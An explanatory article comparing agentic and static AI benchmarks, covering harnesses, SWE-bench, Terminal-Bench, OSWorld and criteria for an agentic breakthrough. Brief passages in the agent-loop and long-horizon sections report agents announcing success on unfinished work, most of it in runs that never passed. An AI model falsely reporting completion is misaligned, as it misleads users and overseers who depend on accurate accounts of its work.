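# Agentic gains in language models and how they differ from gains on static benchmarks

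## Language models, agents and two kinds of test

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and for several years most people used them only to get answers to typed requests. Developers now also run the same models as agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools, receives the result and chooses its next action, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Researchers test answering and acting in different ways, and the pace of recent progress in AI looks different depending on the kind of test.

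### Language models and static benchmarks

A model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Software converts the input text (the prompt) into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. Engineers call one such run inference. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in a single inference call, and that both the prompt and the reply count against this limit. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and contrasts it with the far larger body of text on which the model trained. Windows have become large, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.2. It equates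 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would hold about 2,500.

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions. Graders score one response to each question, and the model has no environment to act in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this kind of test as "a prompt, a response, and grading logic". Examples include multiple-choice exam questions and mathematics problems with known solutions. A model's single-turn score is the share of questions it answers correctly with one attempt at each and no feedback. The test is still static if the model writes pages of reasoning before answering, because nothing outside the model responds while it works.

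### The agent loop

Bolin's post describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then produces reasoning and, instead of a final answer, a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, here one that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the surrounding software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text.

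This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message to the user without a tool call. The main product is usually the set of files the agent has changed, and the final message reports on them. Because the model's own output ends the cycle, an agent can stop too early and report success when the job is only half done.

The software around the model is the harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. It runs the loop, supplies the tools, manages memory and handles retries. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop as essential because without it "the system answers once and stops". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) classifies a single model call with no external action as the limiting case of an agent.

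Managing the context window is one of the harness's harder jobs. Every tool result lengthens the prompt, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill even a large window. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a much shorter list of items that represents it, and the agent continues from that list. Bolin calls this step compaction. Anything the list omits is no longer in the model's context, so the harness affects how well the agent works. Anthropic accordingly says that a test of an agent evaluates the harness and the model together.

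A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt at a task. The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's trajectory ends with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks in which an agent acts in an environment, and graders usually score the state it leaves behind. The agent's actions change what it receives next. Two agents given the same task may be reading entirely different text by their third step, because one opened a file and the other ran a test. Static benchmarks lack this interaction, but both kinds use a fixed set of tasks, and every agent starts an agentic task from the same description and files.

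### One bug in two forms

Software bugs illustrate the difference well because researchers have built both kinds of test from them. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced HumanEvalFix in *OctoPack*. It is a static benchmark of 164 short programming problems. They inserted a subtle bug by hand into a correct solution to each problem, in each of six programming languages. The model receives the faulty function and its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the function gives the right output.

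The first problem in the set gives the model a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The bug is a missing `abs`, the operation that removes a minus sign. Without it, the function can treat a difference of −5 as smaller than a threshold of 1 and wrongly report a close pair. The model has to find the bug and write the corrected function. It does not have to search for the right file, because the faulty code is in the prompt, and it cannot run the tests before its answer is graded.

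*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the agentic counterpart. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. Each task pairs an issue (typically a user's report of a bug or request for a feature) with the project's code as it stood before the maintainers resolved the issue. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the maintainers' solution changed about 33 lines. To grade an attempt, a program applies the proposed change and runs the project's tests. At least one of those tests failed before the maintainers' solution and must now pass, and others check that existing features still work.

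Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built a harness for these tasks and recorded what the agent did. It usually began by writing a small script to reproduce the reported fault, by searching the project for the code responsible, or both. From about the fifth step, it mostly alternated between editing code and running tests. In one trajectory the agent opened a 3,093-line file of code for solving equations, worked out that the program needed to check whether all the powers in an equation were the same, and replaced four lines. When an edit broke the code's syntax, the harness rejected it and returned an error message. This happened at least once in just over half of all trajectories. Most failed edits did not end the attempt, because the agent could read the error and try again, which the static form of HumanEvalFix does not allow.

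The same tasks can be used for either kind of test. When Jimenez and colleagues first ran SWE-bench in 2023, they used no agent. A search program selected files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its whole change in one response. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% this way, and 12.47% when Yang and colleagues ran it as an agent.

Some of that gap comes from which files the model was given. At one setting, the search program found none of the relevant files in almost half of the tasks, whereas an agent can keep searching. Better search would not have closed the gap, because Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of tasks even when its prompt contained exactly the right files.

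By November 2026, benchmarks of this type were nearing saturation, the point at which top scores approach the maximum, according to *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own benchmark gives the agent no bug report, only a project containing many known bugs and an instruction to find and fix as many as it can. On a subset of 20 projects, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 4.8% of the bugs. It fixed 75.3% when the researchers added the text of the original reports, and 87.3% when they also added the line numbers and used a separate run for each bug. This shows that finding a bug can be much harder than fixing it, and HumanEvalFix leaves out most of the finding. The results do not compare static with agentic testing, because the model acted as an agent in every run. The 4.8% score is somewhat harsh, because an agent earns no credit for fixing a real bug that is missing from the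 reference list.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory", which writers on agents often use interchangeably. A long-horizon task takes many dependent steps, so horizon is a property of the task. Context length is a property of the model and is the amount of text it can read at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system and concerns what persists from one step or session to a later one. A session is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent.

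A task can have a very long horizon and need almost no context. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The system sampled several answers for each step, accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes, and completed the puzzle without an error.

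The puzzle is a special case, because the researchers supplied the strategy and every step had one checkable answer. Ordinary computer work is messier, but a harness can apply a similar idea to it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits a long task into subtasks and starts each with a fresh context. After each round, the harness discards the detailed history and keeps a compact record of what a separate checking agent has verified.

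Long context without a long horizon is more familiar. A user can paste a 500-page contract into a chatbot and ask one question about it. In the first SWE-bench runs, models also received up to 50,000 tokens of code in the prompt and gave one response. Claude 2 did worse with 50,000 tokens (1.22%) than with 13,000 (1.96%), which suggests that a model may accept a long input without using it well.

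Chen and colleagues give the example of an assistant that uses long-term memory to store a user's preferences. It might save the fact that someone is vegetarian and look it up months later in a two-line exchange about dinner, where neither the task nor the prompt is long. Conversely, a model with a million-token context window may start every session with no information from earlier ones. *PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes between information in the context window, which the model accesses now, and log files and saved notes, which are accessible because the agent can retrieve them if it needs to.

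People probably confuse the three because a large coding project may call for all of them at once. This confusion can lead them to choose the wrong remedy when an agent fails late in a long task. A larger context window may not be enough. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that models lost accuracy over many simple steps for reasons that went beyond the length of the context.

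### From browsing models to coding agents

Language models began to use tools well before anyone sold them as agents. OpenAI's WebGPT, from late 2021, answered questions by searching the web and reading pages through a text browser. In 2022, ReAct had models alternate between written reasoning and actions, a pattern that the SWE-agent harness adopted in 2024. During 2023, OpenAI built tool calls into its commercial models, and SWE-bench provided a large set of real software tasks for testing such systems. OpenAI released Codex CLI in April 2025, and Anthropic released a rival product, Claude Code, the same year. Ma and colleagues describe harnesses of this kind as the standard layer around a model, and report that the leading coding agents can work on a single project for hours.

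Training changed over the same period. In reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt, for instance by running a test suite. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of output that succeeded more likely. Developers now do part of this training using a particular harness, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), so a model may already be fitted to the software that will run it.

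## What counts as an agentic breakthrough

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agentic breakthrough. The following working definition has four conditions, and an advance has to meet all of them:

1. The tasks need many dependent steps, with feedback from an environment.
2. The success rate rises sharply against the earlier trend.
3. More attempts, more compute or a better harness do not wholly explain the rise.
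4. The rise also appears on tasks for which the developer did not tune the model.

### Reasons for the conditions

A task counts as long only if its steps depend on one another. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts a school mathematics test with a hundred questions as a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. A model could complete more of such a test without getting any better at sustained work. In debugging, by contrast, the right next action depends on everything the programmer has tried so far. Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting months are closer to the school test than they look, and that teams could split them into pieces of a few weeks each. The hours a project takes are therefore poor evidence of how many dependent steps it contains.

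The feedback must also contain something the model could not have worked out alone, such as an error message from an unfamiliar program. The million-move puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues used lacked such feedback, because the rules fixed the result of every move in advance.

A rise in agentic ability counts as sharp only if it is faster than the existing trend. Agents have been improving quickly for years, so if keeping up with the trend were enough, nearly every new model would be a breakthrough. METR, the testing organisation where Cotra works, summarises progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete about half the time. From 2019 through 2025, time horizons on software tasks took a little over six months to double.

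Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a gain breaks from the trend. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Even at two doublings a year, the trend would have reached only about 6.7 hours by then. But the 95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, included 6.7. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra decided that her January forecast, a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, had been much too low. The count of solved tasks is better evidence for her view than the horizon estimate, which did not establish a break from the trend on its own. Anthropic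 has since released stronger models.

The condition about attempts, compute and harnesses excludes gains that come wholly from those sources. Compute here means the computing power an agent uses during an attempt. It doesn't include training, because excluding gains from more training would exclude most advances. The condition says "wholly" because developers often release a new model and a new harness together, so a gain may come from both. A fair comparison runs the old and new models in the same harness, with the same budget and number of attempts. The source of a gain doesn't matter to a user whose bug is fixed, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict how the model will perform in different software.

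Tuning matters because developers train models on automatically checked tasks, and a score can rise simply because the training tasks resembled the test. In the extreme case, called leakage, the training data contain the answers. Chen and colleagues cite research that found a substantial share of reported SWE-bench solutions reflected leakage or weak tests rather than real fixes. Narrow tuning is more defensible, since a company that sells an agent for tax returns ought to train it on tax returns, but the agent's success there would reveal little about other work. Testers can look for wider improvement with private tasks, tasks written after training ended, or tasks from another field. Outsiders will probably find this condition the hardest to check because they rarely know what a model was trained on.

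### Mathematics from a single prompt

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 6, 2026 is a hard case for the condition about environments. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers with results on 372 of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. The work clearly needed many dependent steps. One paper settles whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the same release.

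*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This doesn't settle whether they count as an agentic breakthrough, because the number of prompts leaves out any later interaction between the model and its environment. A coding agent, for example, may run hundreds of commands after one prompt.

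The model may have only reasoned in text, writing out arguments and checking them itself. Nothing outside the model would then have responded while it worked, and the 4,000 problems would have amounted to a very hard static benchmark. Or it may have run calculations, or submitted draft proofs to Lean (a language for writing proofs that a computer can check) and revised them after each rejection. Lean would then have been an environment in the full sense. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) asked in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* whether the model generated each proof in one shot or through an iterative process. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI published the prompts for only those ten.

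OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), is some evidence that the October results came from reasoning alone. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it formalised the arguments in Lean only after that. The evidence is weak because OpenAI may have changed its procedure by October.

A reasoning gain improves what a model can work out from information it already has, while an agentic gain improves its ability to complete tasks where it must act to get some of the information it needs. A clear example of a reasoning gain came in 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model had no internet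 access, external tools or code. Just over a year later, OpenAI's model was solving open research problems in mathematics.

The October results do better on the compute condition. OpenAI had used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The average October result used only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most compute-heavy chat service. That average excludes failures. If every failed problem used as much, the total would be about 32 hours for each problem with a result, still tiny beside the Navier–Stokes effort. At least one major result is an exception, since Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's 199-page number theory paper did not come from the standard procedure.

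Tuning is harder to judge. OpenAI is unlikely to have tuned the model for particular problems, because the problems were open, so the training data could not have contained published solutions, and the results span most broad areas of mathematics. But it may have tuned the model for mathematics as a whole. Marcus allows that the system could be a step towards general intelligence, or could merely exploit Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers. The October release is not enough to tell which is true without results from other fields.

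### Better harnesses and repeated attempts

A better harness can raise an unchanged model's score enough to look like a breakthrough. GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench rose more than ninefold when Yang and colleagues ran it as an agent. Chen and colleagues treat this as a general pattern in which the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better one.

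This is mostly an elicitation gain, meaning better use of an ability the model already had. GPT-4 Turbo could already read error messages and correct its code, but a test that allowed only one response gave it no chance to. "Elicitation" fits less well when a harness adds something the model lacks, such as a store of notes that persists between sessions. The system as a whole can then do something new, but the definition still excludes the improvement if the harness accounts for all of it.

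Prompts can have a similar effect. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of the prompt behind one successful proof was there to get the model to put in the necessary effort. People can also elicit an ability by hand. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) describes proof attempts from February that involved manual interaction with the models, whereas most of the October results needed one prompt. A better model could explain this change, but so could a better prompt or harness that did what people had done in February. Researchers could test this by running the older model with the newer prompt and harness. If it improved just as much, the gain would have come from better elicitation.

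Picking the best of many attempts raises a score without improving the agent. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten will succeed at least once in 22 independent attempts about 90% of the time. If a program can reliably check the results, as Lean can with proofs, the developer can build the selection into the system and users get the benefit. The agent saves much less work if a person has to read all 22 attempts.

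Repeated attempts can still reveal a real improvement in the model. If an old model failed all of a thousand attempts at a task and a new one succeeds in one attempt out of ten, with the same harness and budget per attempt, the selection procedure did not create the difference. The models should be compared by their success rates on a single attempt, or on an equal number of attempts.

A developer can also report only the problems its model solved, and readers may then mistake a low success rate for a high one. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that the company had not said how many problems the model failed to solve. For October, OpenAI did give the number attempted, so readers can calculate that the model obtained results on about 9% of them.

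### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Even a fair comparison between two models can exaggerate how suddenly an ability appeared. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from all-or-nothing metrics.

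Suppose a task has 20 checks, and four successive models satisfy 14, 16, 18 and 20 of them. With partial credit, they score 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. If the grader gives credit only when all 20 checks succeed, they score 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%. The models improved by the same amount each time, but the second scoring rule makes that progress look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues took results that had looked sudden, re-plotted them with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. They did accept that some real discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

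*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested the argument by replacing right-or-wrong scoring with continuous metrics on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. One metric was the probability the model gave to the correct choice. The other was the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each choice and the truth (1 for the correct choice, 0 for the others), then averages these sums over all questions. Both metrics still improved abruptly once the model's pre-training loss, its error in predicting text during initial training, fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not all.

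Agentic benchmarks are especially likely to make gradual improvement look sudden, because graders usually score only the final state. On SWE-bench, a change that fails one required test earns no more than no change at all. Long tasks add to the effect, since small gains in the accuracy of each step compound. Averaging scores over many tasks can reduce it. If the tasks vary widely in difficulty, an improving agent starts to pass them one at a time, and the average rises gradually. All-or-nothing scoring produces a sharp rise in the average mainly when many tasks become solvable at about the same level of skill.

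The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues therefore weakens the inference that a sudden rise must reflect an abrupt or unpredictable change in the model, but it does not show that the rise is unreal. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues did not object to all-or-nothing metrics as such. Users often have good reason to prefer such a metric because they want the task finished. For example, if an agent completes only nine of the ten steps needed to book a flight, the traveller still has no seat.

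### The point at which people delegate

Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, checking an agent's work takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. Suppose also that if the agent fails, the person must do the task from scratch. Delegating then takes an average of *c* + (1 − *p*)*h* hours of the person's time, which saves *ph* − *c* hours compared with doing the task alone. Delegation therefore saves time on average when *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. For a two-hour task that takes half an hour to check, the agent must succeed more than 25% of the time. At a 20% success rate the user loses six minutes on average, and at 90% the user saves an hour and 18 minutes.

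When unfinished work has no value to a user, how much an agent saves them depends on its chance of finishing the whole task. An agent that improves from satisfying 14 of 20 checks to 18 still saves them nothing, because the benefit comes only when it satisfies all 20. A jump in whole-task success can therefore matter a great deal even when the underlying skill rises smoothly. This argument is weaker when unfinished work has value. A programmer may need only a few minutes to repair an almost correct change, and partial credit is then a better guide to the agent's usefulness.

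In this model, adoption can jump without an agentic breakthrough. If *p* rises from 20% to 30% on its earlier trend, many people with two-hour tasks of this kind might start delegating within a few months, and usage would jump. The agent's improvement would still fail the condition about a sharp rise. Adoption can also jump when the agent has not changed, for example because better software makes its work quicker to check, which lowers *c*. An advance that raises whole-task success sharply above its trend can qualify as a breakthrough even if partial scores rose smoothly, provided it meets the other conditions.

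| Case | Deciding fact | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts | OpenAI has not disclosed whether the model received outside feedback as it worked | Borderline; a reasoning gain on present evidence |
| An unchanged model in a better harness | The harness explains the whole rise | Elicitation gain, or a gain for the system if the harness adds something new |
| The best of many attempts | A single attempt is no more likely to succeed | Not a breakthrough |
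| Smooth improvement reaches the point of delegation | Whole-task success either stays on its trend or breaks from it | Wider adoption if it stays on trend; possibly a breakthrough if it breaks from it |

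## Where agents have improved sharply

Differences between published scores rarely reflect changes in the model alone, because benchmark developers also repair tasks and lengthen time limits. A jump between two headline scores may come as much from changes to the test as from a better agent. It is safest to compare scores from the same version of a benchmark, and to compare a new model with the best earlier model from any company, because a company that had fallen behind can make a large jump just by catching up.

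### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro

The best model resolved about 2% of SWE-bench issues in 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues released the benchmark. OpenAI published a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 and dropped those with unclear descriptions or faulty tests, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The agent does not see the tests that grade its change. Most of the tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

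The best score on this set rose from 74.9% in August 2025 to 80.9% in February 2026, and was above 95% by June. R&D World (2026) reproduces figures from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, scored 95.0%.

Scores rose from 2% to 75% in a little under two years, with results such as Yang and colleagues' 12% along the way. This growth was fast but looks steady across many models. The later gains are harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February because models had seen some of the solutions in training and because its audit found flaws that made about 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible. An agent that failed all 82 would score at most 83.6%, so scores in the nineties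 are weak evidence of better engineering.

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is about seven percentage points a month, roughly twice the average pace on SWE-bench up to August 2025. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and scores tend to move fastest through the middle of the scale. The growth was very rapid but shows no obvious discontinuity. R&D World's table lists intermediate scores of 58.6% for GPT-5.5, 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 77.8% for an early version of Mythos, just below the 80.3% of Mythos 5.

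Extra computing power does not seem to explain all of the improvement in agents. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz reports a large improvement on SWE-bench Pro after controlling for cost, with Mythos ahead at every price. However, OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Harder coding tests also rank the top models differently. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, reports a basic solve rate and a stricter "tasteful" rate that also takes account of code quality and design. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) gives basic rates of 56.8% for GPT-5.5 and 46.5% for Fable 5. On the stricter measure, Fable 5 scored 29.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 15.9%. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by only about four points on that measure and used many more tokens.

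### Terminal-Bench

In Terminal-Bench, the agent works in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. It receives written instructions and a prepared set of files and programs, and an automatic checker examines what it leaves behind. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, with 89 tasks, and reported that every agent scored below 65%. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team fixed 28 of those tasks and called the result version 2.1. Most of the agents they re-tested scored higher on version 2.1, one by about 12 points.

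By July, Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Terminal-Bench team then released version 3.0, a new set of 74 tasks that involve producing work such as chip designs, formal proofs, engineering drawings and music scores. Fable 5 scored 33.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%. The new tasks also separated the models better. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

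In August, the Terminal-Bench team released version 4.0, which removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours for every task. The leading models then rarely or never ran out of time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, lists Fable 5 at 44.5% on this version, almost 11 points above the 33.8% it had on version 3.0 in July. Fable 5 itself had not changed, so comparing its July score with a newer model's score on version 4.0 would mistake the effect of changes to the test for progress by the newer model.

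On version 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, more than 20 points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3%. Most of that gain was catching up with Anthropic, which had already released Claude Opus 5, at 52.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1, at 55.8%. Astra raised the best score by only about two points. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the two leaders are even closer, at 58.2% and 57.9%.

Anthropic's models improved quickly over the same months. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench (since renamed Terminal-Bench 3.0), at a lower cost per task. The lower cost is good evidence that the gain did not come from spending more on each attempt.

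Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, shows the clearest sharp rise of the group. When the Terminal-Bench team first tested models on it, with three attempts per task, Opus 5 led with 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4% and Fable 5 at 21.4%. OpenAI's launch page lists 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score more than doubled within one round of releases, and models from two companies improved sharply.

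The case is still incomplete because the benchmark is too new to have an earlier trend. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so the models may have used different amounts of compute, and outsiders can't tell whether either company trained its model on similar scientific tasks. The rise does meet the definition's feedback condition, since agents had to run analyses and work from the results.

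### Tasks that run for hours

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each of its 46 long tasks into separately graded parts, so agents can earn partial credit. An agent may have to repair a broken program for analysing climate data, rewrite three software libraries from bare outlines, or play chess against a program far stronger than any person. In another task, it acts as an outside lawyer on four matters with about 600 documents.

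The reward for a task is a weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here r is the score on each part, from 0 to 1, and w is that part's weight. Suppose a task has four equally weighted parts, and an agent completes three and gets 0.6 on the fourth. Its reward is 0.9. The researchers count a task as passed at 0.95 or above, so this attempt would fail but still raise the agent's average reward.

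Agents had 90 minutes per task. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed seven of the 46 tasks (15.2%). xAI's Grok 4.5 did best of the 17 models in the October revision of the paper, passing 13 tasks (28.3%). Across all models, only 6.4% of runs passed, but another 63% made some real progress. Ninety runs came close, with a reward between 0.75 and 0.95, compared with 50 that passed.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repaired the original tasks, added 31 and doubled the time limit to three hours. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent must reconstruct a scientific or engineering program without seeing its code. It receives six examples of the program's behaviour, and the grader tests the agent's version on three hidden ones. GPT-6 Astra passed 37 of the 77 tasks (48.1%), and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32 (41.6%).

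Most of the rise from 15.2% to 48.1% for OpenAI's models in three months came from changes to the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 15.2% to 41.6% between the benchmark's two versions, and the new model accounts for only the last 6.5 points. Even on the older group of tasks, which gained one task, Sol's passes doubled from 7 of 46 to 14 of 47. The longer time limit probably explains only part of this, because Sol's average reward on those tasks rose only from 0.53 after one hour to 0.58 after three. The repairs may explain much of the rest.

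Astra's advantage was also limited to the reconstruction tasks. It passed 24 of those 30 tasks, while Sol passed 18 and no other model passed more than nine. On the other 47 tasks, Astra passed 13, one fewer than Sol. These results are weak evidence of a general agentic gain, although they could reflect a real breakthrough in working out how an unfamiliar program behaves. In the first 40 steps, Astra also wrote or edited files more often than Sol (about a third of commands versus 14%) and repeated earlier commands less often (28% versus 50%).

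Whenever an agent announced that it had finished, the harness checked the work and resumed the run if the work failed, which is help an ordinary user would not give. Astra and Sol typically made their first announcement after seven or eight minutes, and 92% of all such announcements came in runs that never passed. Without the check, many of these runs would have ended early with a false report of success.

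### Computer use and the time each task takes

Many programs have no convenient text commands, so an agent has to use them as a person does. The OSWorld benchmark appeared in 2024 and contains 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, agents click, type, scroll and drag, and they read descriptions of what is on the screen. A script then checks the final state, for example whether the right file exists with the right contents.

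When OSWorld launched, the best agent completed 12.24% of its tasks and people completed 72.36%, according to systems-analysis.ru. The project's maintainers corrected the tasks and graders in July 2025 and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. In R&D World's June 2026 table, GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and Mythos 5 scored 85.0%. An early version of Mythos had already scored 85.4%, so progress had nearly stopped by then. Over the whole period, the best score rose by an average of about three points a month.

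The same group released OSWorld 2.0 on June 26, 2026. It has 108 workflows, and Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* puts the median time for a skilled person to complete one at about 1.6 hours. It also distinguishes binary accuracy, the share of tasks in which the agent satisfies every checkpoint, from the partial score, the average share of checkpoints it satisfies.

This distinction matters for OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra. Its 72.6%, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is a partial score on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. It does not mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the workflows. Opus 5 shows how large the difference can be. It has a partial score of 70.2% in OpenAI's table, but its best binary accuracy on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is 44.3%. (The leaderboard figure is not restricted to the offline subset, so the two are only roughly comparable.)

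Full completion has improved faster than the partial scores suggest. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a report on a talk by one of the researchers, gives 20.6% as the best result in the original paper. Within a few months, Opus 5 more than doubled that, scoring 44.3% at maximum effort. Some of the increase may come from effort settings or chance, because Opus 5 scored 33.0% at medium effort, 36.9% at high and 33.3% at the next setting up. With only 108 tasks, differences of a few points mean little. The doubling is promising, but only the maximum-effort run achieved it, so it is weak evidence on its own.

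OpenAI also reported that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Agents can often do better if they are allowed to work longer, but Astra scored seven points higher in 47% less time, which makes it much less likely that extra compute alone explains the gain. The times come from simulations of the delays a user would experience, so real sessions may differ.

Time also affects whether an agent is worth using. A person who needs the result before starting something else has to wait, even if the agent's work is easy to check. A skilled person typically needs about 96 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, so Sol would save such a user little time at 75 minutes and much more at 40. The difference hardly matters for work that runs overnight. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) had already found that agents with reasonable accuracy took inefficient routes and caused long delays, and treated faster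 agents as crucial for wide adoption.

A time limit can change the ranking of models. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 came fourth after three hours but would have come ninth if the test had stopped after one. It needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a typical task, but each step took more than two minutes, so its low one-hour score would have reflected slow responses more than poor decisions.

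A faster agent can also cost more. Li and colleagues estimated that Astra cost $397 per task on the same benchmark, while Sol cost $68. Astra used only about 18% more tokens, so nearly all of the difference came from its higher price per token. The estimates leave out the discounts that developers give when an agent resends text the model has already processed, so real bills would probably be lower.

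### Finding a weakness in HAWK

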